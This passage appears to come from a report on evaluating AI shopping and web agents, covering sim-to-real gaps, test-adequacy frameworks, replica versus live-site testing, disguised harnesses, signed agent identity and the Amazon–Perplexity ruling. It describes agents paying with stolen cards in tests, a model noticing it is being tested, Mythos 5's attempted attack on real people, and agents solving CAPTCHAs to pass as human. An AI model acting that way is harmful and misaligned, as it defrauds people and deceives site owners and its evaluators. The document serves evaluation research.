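*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is a detailed comparison of this kind. It examines whether agents that control a smart home in simulation would have the same success with real devices. Nothing in the home tried to detect a test, so the study shows how to measure a gap between two settings, but not how often bot detection causes one.

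The researchers gave the same commands to a simulator called SimuHome and to smart lights in a real home, where a camera recorded the result. All 240 trials passed in the simulator, but in the home, whether a trial passed depended on what the researchers checked and when.

| What the researchers checked in the home | Failures among the 240 simulator passes |
|---|---|
| The result at the moment the command reported completion | 240 |
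| The state that the software reported at a set time | 20 |
| The light that the camera saw at a set time | 42 |
| The light once it had settled | 0 |

The 42 failures that the camera recorded lasted less than a second. Every light eventually reached the correct state, so checking only the final state would have missed them all. In a smaller pilot, the researchers turned a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. In all five of those trials, the camera showed the light still on, although the software usually reported that it was off.

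A delay this short hardly matters for a lamp. Zhan and colleagues chose lamps because failures would be harmless, and they are more concerned about devices such as a heater on a smart plug. A delay of less than a second would rarely matter for those devices either, but some delays were much longer. When someone switched on a television without using the software, the software still recorded the old state at least about 160 seconds later, so an agent that relied on it could act on false information.

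"False clearance risk" is the researchers' term for the share of simulator passes that fail in deployment. For the lights that the camera saw, it was 42 of 240, or 17.5%. In the gift card comparison, 12 of the 94 tasks that showed no harm in the harness did show harm in the deployment-like setting, so the equivalent figure is about 13%.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a second simulator would have caught the failures. They compared both simulators' verdicts with stored results from 160 trials in the home. The second simulator updates only every tenth of a second, so it couldn't assess the 40 trials with the shortest delay. The two simulators gave the same verdict on all of the remaining 120, and both passed 21 trials that the camera had recorded as failures.

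The second simulator added no independent check. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial lowered the apparent risk slightly, from 30/160 (18.75%) to 21/120 (17.5%), but only because it left out a quarter of the trials. Two replicas of a shop could similarly agree if neither had any bot detection.

The failures followed a pattern. For example, they were more common when turning a light off than on. The researchers calculated failure rates from their earlier trials and fixed these as predictions before testing them on a different arrangement, in which a door sensor triggered a lamp. In this test, the original passes came from a software version of the home's system, not from SimuHome. The researchers measured the predictions' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect.

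In 11 sessions with 132 trials, the researchers' predictions always beat a simpler method that ignored the type of check and whether the light was turning on or off. However, looking up each device's past delays worked better than the researchers' method in seven of the last eight sessions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.088. Curtains kept the lighting controlled in those sessions, and the researchers suggest that memorised delays work best when conditions stay the same. Six of the eight sessions also produced the same 12 outcomes, so they provide less independent evidence than the number of trials suggests.

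Most of these trials used fixed commands. Live agents are harder to compare because they may choose different actions in each setting. One agent, which planned its steps in advance, took the actions the scenario required in all 32 trials, and the camera recorded 12 failures. Another did so in only 23 of 32, so the researchers gave no failure rate for it. Runs on a live shop would probably be even harder to match because the pages also change.

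The 17.5% figure comes from one home's devices at particular delays. At an office and a second home, the researchers found no false passes for completion, reported state or final state in 200 trials. The switches there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras couldn't time events shorter than a second, so the researchers drew no conclusion about brief failures.

### State where the result applies

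Zhan and colleagues end each comparison with one of three verdicts. They *clear* a simulator's pass if evidence from the home supports it, *escalate* if trials that passed in the simulator failed in the home, and *abstain* if the evidence is missing or unreliable. For instance, before using the camera's evidence from a session, they checked that the camera could distinguish a light that was on from one that was off. It failed this check in some sessions because of daylight or dusk, and they did not count those sessions as agreement.

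An evaluator of web agents could use the same three verdicts. If a shop blocked a run before the checkout, the evaluator would abstain from judging what the agent does there. The evaluator would escalate the 12 tasks that showed harm only in the deployment-like setting. The evaluator could clear a result if the agent reached the checkout and refused in both settings, but only for the kind of shop, account and product in the test.

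An evaluation report should include the number of abstentions, because an evaluator who quietly dropped every difficult run could show almost perfect agreement between test and deployment. Zhan and colleagues publish their counts for this reason.

A verdict also needs a precise claim to apply to. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set out what a test environment can support. Their June 2026 framework treats the step from a test result to a claim about deployment as an argument that rests on six kinds of assumption:

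- **Fidelity:** the environment represents the parts of the real world that matter.
- **Coverage:** the test includes the relevant events and attackers.
- **Observability:** the records capture what is needed to explain the outcome.
- **Containment:** the test limits the harm that the system can do while it runs.
- **Transfer:** the result extends to the intended setting.
- **Governance:** someone with the authority to do so reviews the evidence and decides how to use it.

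Singh and colleagues judge how well a test supports a claim using 15 more specific dimensions, such as network realism, reproducibility and evidence of transfer to the real world. They grade each as strong, moderate, weak or absent. The overall grade can't be higher than the lowest grade among the dimensions the claim needs, so a claim that needs dimensions graded strong, strong and weak has weak support at best.

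In one of their examples, an agent completes most of its tasks on copies of websites and with simulated tools. Full records and a fixed set of tasks can give the test strong observability and reproducibility. But if nobody has tested whether permission checks would limit the agent's access to real accounts, there is no evidence on containment. Even a high score can then support only the claim that the agent completes those tasks with those tools, not that it is safe with real accounts.

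The framework explains why more runs of the gift card test might not help. Another 1,000 runs on the same cloud server would make the result more reproducible, but would provide no evidence about runs from customers' home connections and established accounts. Without a comparison between the two conditions, any claim about those customers is limited. The evaluator could instead claim only that the agent committed no fraud in 200 runs, 50 of which reached the checkout, using a cloud server and new accounts.

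The rule is deliberately cautious, but it relies on judgement both to grade the dimensions and to choose which ones a claim needs. A developer could make a claim look better supported by leaving out a dimension, though Singh and colleagues forbid doing this only because the grade is inconvenient. They also point out that the result is not a probability of safety, and that strong grades on every dimension don't prove a claim.

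A company that already has an agent in use could start from its deployment records instead. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method for replacing a controller that already operates safely with a new one trained in simulation. The method uses the old controller's records to estimate how much harm the new one would cause, giving more weight to actions that the new one would take more often. If the old controller takes an action 10% of the time and the new one would take it 30% of the time, that step has a weight of 3. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

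The company deploys the new controller only if the upper limit on its estimated harm is acceptable. The simulator's accuracy doesn't affect this guarantee, though a poor simulator may mean the company needs more real data. The method also limits the total risk over repeated updates. If every new version had a separate 5% chance of passing wrongly, a company that kept releasing versions would eventually approve an unsafe one. In its simplest form, the method allocates half the total allowed risk to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on, so the sum never exceeds the total.

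Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three control benchmarks, not on web agents. The method would be difficult to apply to an agent that takes dozens of steps on a website, because the multiplied weights could become very large. It also assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller takes it, which would be false if a shop recognised the new model and blocked it.

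### What the procedure can miss

The matched comparison also can't detect treatment that affects both settings equally. Suppose that in 30 of the 100 tasks, shops recognised the agent in both settings and showed it a page with every gift card out of stock. These tasks would be among the 82 with no harm in either setting. Among the other 70, the harm rates would be 9% in the harness and 23% in the deployment-like setting, compared with 6% and 16% across all 100. The *p*-value would still be 0.013, because McNemar's test uses only tasks whose results differ between settings.

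A control task might expose such a page, because the agent couldn't buy a card even with permission. The control would not help if the shop altered only something the control doesn't use, such as a warning about a seller. Comparing saved pages from the two settings wouldn't help either, because they would match. The evaluator would need a copy of the page from an ordinary customer's visit.

The same applies to the model's own suspicions. If the wording of a task makes the model think it is in a test, the same wording may make it think so on a home computer too. Results from the two settings would then match each other but not the model's behavior in real use.

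A comparison that ends the same day can also miss delayed responses in both of the settings it compares. Checking the accounts and orders again a week later would catch some of them, such as cancelled payments. One deployment-like setting also can't represent every customer. An agent that behaves well with one established account may face different checks with another, and repeating the test with the first account won't reveal this.

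Even a well-supported result can go out of date when a shop changes its defences or a developer updates the agent. An evaluator can detect a new general block with little effort by repeating the permitted purchase from time to time, but would also need to repeat the risky task to detect a change in how the agent responds to a stolen card.

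## Should agents be tested on replicas, on live services or with the site's consent?

To compare a test with deployment, an evaluator first has to decide where to run the agent. The gift card test could use a mock shop the evaluator controls, a real shop whose owner doesn't know about the test, or a real shop whose owner has agreed to it.

### What a replica can imitate

The best argument for a replica is that nothing an agent does there can hurt anyone, and the tester can reset everything for the next model. The usual complaint is that replicas are too simple. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by imitating 17 popular phone apps, including WeChat, Amazon, Booking.com and Uber Eats.

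Fifteen volunteers supplied examples of everyday tasks, such as finding and buying a product. For each app, human developers specified the pages, the data and the route through each task, and an AI coding agent wrote the app. The developers then ran and corrected it until it matched their specification. The benchmark has 557 tasks. The harness restores the same starting state before each one, so every agent sees the same products and prices. The evaluation checks the outcome, such as whether the agent placed the order, and accepts any route to it.

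The researchers tested how realistic the simulated apps looked by showing seven people matching images from real and simulated apps and asking which were real. With single screenshots, the judges couldn't decide in 46.3% of 510 cases. When they chose, they mistook the simulation for the real app 19.0% of the time. With sequences of screenshots, the figures were 35.7% and 15.2%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the apps are hard to tell apart, although judges who made a choice could usually see a difference, since guessing would have produced errors half the time. An AI model might notice different things from the human judges.

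The apps also resemble the originals only in appearance and navigation. The researchers deliberately left out advertisements, personal recommendations, live feeds, network delays and loading failures. They don't list bot detection or fraud checks among these omissions, but the apps aren't connected to commercial services, user accounts or payment systems, so presumably no company is checking the simulated Amazon for suspicious new accounts.

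The absence of a shop's defences is an advantage when measuring ability, because they can't be the reason an agent fails. The best of 19 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.27% of the tasks, but only 28.15% of those that take a person at least 11 steps. Every agent failed the same 28.55% of the tasks. Opus 4.7 is several releases old, and current models would probably do better. In a safety test, evaluators could mistake failures like these for caution.

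AppSim-Bench doesn't measure safety, but Feng and colleagues suggest adding security-sensitive tasks in future. Researchers can change the apps' tasks, logic and data, so a tester could add a stolen card to the simulated Amazon, or a mock fraud check that rejects it, and see what the agent tries next. However, the tester would have to guess how the fraud check should work, because companies rarely explain their real ones.

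### What only a live service can show

The main reason to test on a live service is that its checks are real. A replica can show whether a shop's defences would stop an agent only if the tester already knows what those defences do. Feng and colleagues accept that studies in real apps are still needed to judge how well agents cope in deployment.

Live services are difficult to test on because they change. Feng and colleagues give the example of a shopping task that depends on the contents of a cart, which may be available in one run but not in another. WebVoyager and the benchmarks on physical phones have the same problem.

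Harmful tasks are a more serious problem. A fraudulent order could take the last item in stock or lose the shop money, and a test message could reach a stranger. A tester can reduce the risk by owning both the "stolen" card and the account it belongs to, or by stopping the agent before the final step. But stopping early leaves the most important step untested, and an agent may not keep to the plan, as Mythos 5's attempted attack on real people showed.

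Even a harmless live test may break a site's rules. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) reports that United Airlines' terms forbid robots and other automated tools without prior written permission. Delta says it acts against unauthorised automated activity. eBay says it doesn't ban every outside shopping agent and is mainly concerned with unauthorised uses such as scraping, but some users say it suspended their accounts. Testers may therefore be unable to predict how a site will respond from its published rules alone.

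### The dispute over disguise

Some testers may want to make a harness look like a human visitor, much as Jueckstock and colleagues did with one of their two browsers. This could make agent tests more realistic, because a shop that recognises a harness may block it in ways that customers at home never see.

Site owners have good reason to object to disguised tests, because they can't tell a researcher from a thief. If researchers publish a method that gets a harness past the checks, thieves can use it too, but if they keep it secret, nobody else can repeat the test.

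Disguising the test harness may not even make the test realistic. Some products identify themselves to sites or run in the cloud, so a disguised harness could be blocked less often than the product. A tester who wants to know what customers experience can run the released product on an ordinary home computer, with a genuine account. The site's terms may still forbid this, but the tester doesn't have to give the site false information about the visitor.

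The disagreement is sharper over CAPTCHAs because they require visitors to show that they are human. An agent that solves one by itself falsely indicates that it is human, whatever the tester's purpose. Testing an agent this way may also poorly reflect normal use, since some products hand the CAPTCHA to the user. Akkil and colleagues' benchmark also allows this.

Having the user solve a CAPTCHA doesn't fully settle whether the agent should continue. The user may see themselves as the visitor and the agent as a tool, like a browser, and so see nothing wrong with letting it continue. The site owner may see the agent as the visitor and have intended the check to keep automation out of everything that follows.

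### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A US court has considered much the same question, which PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) describes as whether the user or the software is "actually there" when an AI assistant browses. Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). A lower court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, that stopped Perplexity's agent from buying things on Amazon for its users.

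The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In the court's view, it was the user who accessed the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban would "impair consumer choice" and limit a new technology.

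Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit was still open in early November.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar this kind of traffic, which goes further than the ruling. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under hacking law. The decision doesn't settle whether breaking a site's terms is a breach of contract, and it doesn't require shops to let agents in. Amazon started blocking Meta's Muse after the ruling.

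The court's reasoning helps testers most when the test resembles ordinary shopping, with an agent buying something through the tester's own account. Relying on it for the gift card test would be risky, because paying with a stranger's stolen card would be fraud whether the court treated the tester or the agent as the visitor.

### Signed identity

An agent can also identify itself in a way that a site can verify. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare supports, uses digital signatures for this:

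1. The company that operates the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on the web.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign details of the request, including which site it is for and when the signature expires.
3. The software sends the signature with the request and identifies the public key that matches it.
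4. The site, or the network company that protects it, uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone made the signature with another key, copied it from a request to a different site, or sent it after it expired.
5. If the check succeeds, the site knows which company operates the agent and can admit it, limit it or refuse it.

A valid signature doesn't show whether an agent will behave well, and requiring one makes some products harder for outsiders to test. Only OpenAI holds the private keys for its agents, so a tester who runs an OpenAI model in a separate harness can't sign as ChatGPT. To get the access a shop gives ChatGPT, the tester would have to use ChatGPT itself or get OpenAI's help.

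*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes a draft standard that uses signed requests, as Web Bot Auth does, but also covers authorisation, meaning what an agent may do once a site knows whose it is.

### A standard for agents and businesses

Many site owners have no simple way to give an agent limited access. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) argues that they must either block all automation or build complicated sign-in systems. It proposes a file in which a site states what agents may do. For example, a site might let a travel assistant check for free seats but require a person's approval to book one.

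Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, are working on a larger project, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners that include Walmart, Stripe and Shopify. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page, which lists its co-founder's posts, dates the announcement to 6 October 2026, the first draft to 9 October and version 1.0 to 13 November.

According to its website, the Personal Agent Protocol lets a company publish a file with instructions for starting a session and a list of what agents can use, such as web pages, direct software connections or the company's own agent. The user signs in on the company's page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user has signed in, and ask for the user's approval before a booking. The website presents this as an alternative to the current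 situation, in which companies try to detect agents and agents try to avoid detection.

According to Sierra, version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol is turned on for everyone who uses Muse and for every merchant on Shopify. But *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (9bow, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that three Shopify shops and the banking service Mercury were still publishing version 0.4 when checked on 17 November. Version 0.4 isn't compatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used their files. The project has more than 100 design partners, but some are only exploring possible uses. Payments tied to a user's signed approval are planned but not yet available.

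It is also unclear whether sites will settle on one standard. Stripe and Shopify already belong to a rival protocol run by Visa (Dina, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, 2026). Retailers still differ on whether and how they let agents in (PYMNTS, *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026).

The protocol could change what a safety test measures. Muse now looks for the protocol's file first on every site it visits. If a tester connects Meta's model to a harness that only clicks through web pages, the test may cover a way of using sites that the product increasingly avoids. The result also depends on the user's permissions. An agent that may view an account but not change it can't make a fraudulent purchase through that session, even if the model attempts one. With wider permissions, it might reach the checkout at a shop that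 would previously have blocked it.

### What consent adds and what it can hide

These standards are meant for agents that serve customers, so a tester who wants to attempt fraud would still need a separate agreement with the site owner. The owner could then set limits, cancel the test orders and keep the software from accidentally blocking the harness.

The owner's records may be even more useful, because they could show which check flagged the agent, whether the shop altered a page, and whether it marked an account for later restriction.

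Testing with a site's consent can change the service that the test is supposed to examine. If a shop exempts the test harness from its fraud checks as well as its bot detection, the agent may complete payments that would have failed for a customer's agent. The test would then resemble one on a replica with more realistic pages. To avoid this, the owner can leave the checks on and agree only to cancel the orders afterwards. The shop would still block some runs, but each block would be evidence about its defences, and the owner could help find the cause.

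The shop's owner may not control every check. A network company may filter visitors and a payment company may assess the card, so the tester may need their agreement too. Staff who know about the test might watch orders more closely. The owner might also want a say in what the tester publishes.

Shops that agree to host tests are unlikely to be typical. They may have better security teams, or more confidence in their defences, than shops that refuse. Scam sites have no reason to agree, so testers can't rely on consent to study how agents respond to them.

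### Matching the test to the claim

Which option is best depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Suitable test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How willing the model is to do harm | A replica that lets the agent reach the harmful step | Real checks, and how the agent reacts to them |
| How the released product behaves | The product itself, with harmless tasks on live sites that permit them and harmful tasks on a replica | Harmful acts on live sites |
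| How much harm gets past real defences | A live service whose owner has agreed and left its checks on | Sites that refuse, and scam sites |

Testers can direct the released product to a replica shop, as Guardio did when it sent Comet to a fake Walmart. This keeps the product's own safeguards in place without exposing a real shop to fraud.

Suppose a model pays with a stolen card in 20% of runs at a mock shop. The released product, which has extra safeguards, does so in 12% of runs at the same shop. At a real shop that has agreed to the test and left its checks on, the product completes the payment in 3% of runs. All three figures can be correct. The 20% is most useful to a company that wants to build its own product on the model, the 12% to the product's developer, and the 3% to the shop. If the developer reported 3% as the model's tendency to commit fraud, the figure would be too low by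 a factor of almost seven.

The agent may behave differently on the real shop's pages, or give up earlier, so it would also be wrong to conclude from the 3% and the 12% that the shop stops three quarters of fraudulent payments. The shop's records could show the actual share. If the agent tried to pay in 20 of 200 runs and succeeded in six, the checks stopped 14 of the 20 attempts, or 70%.
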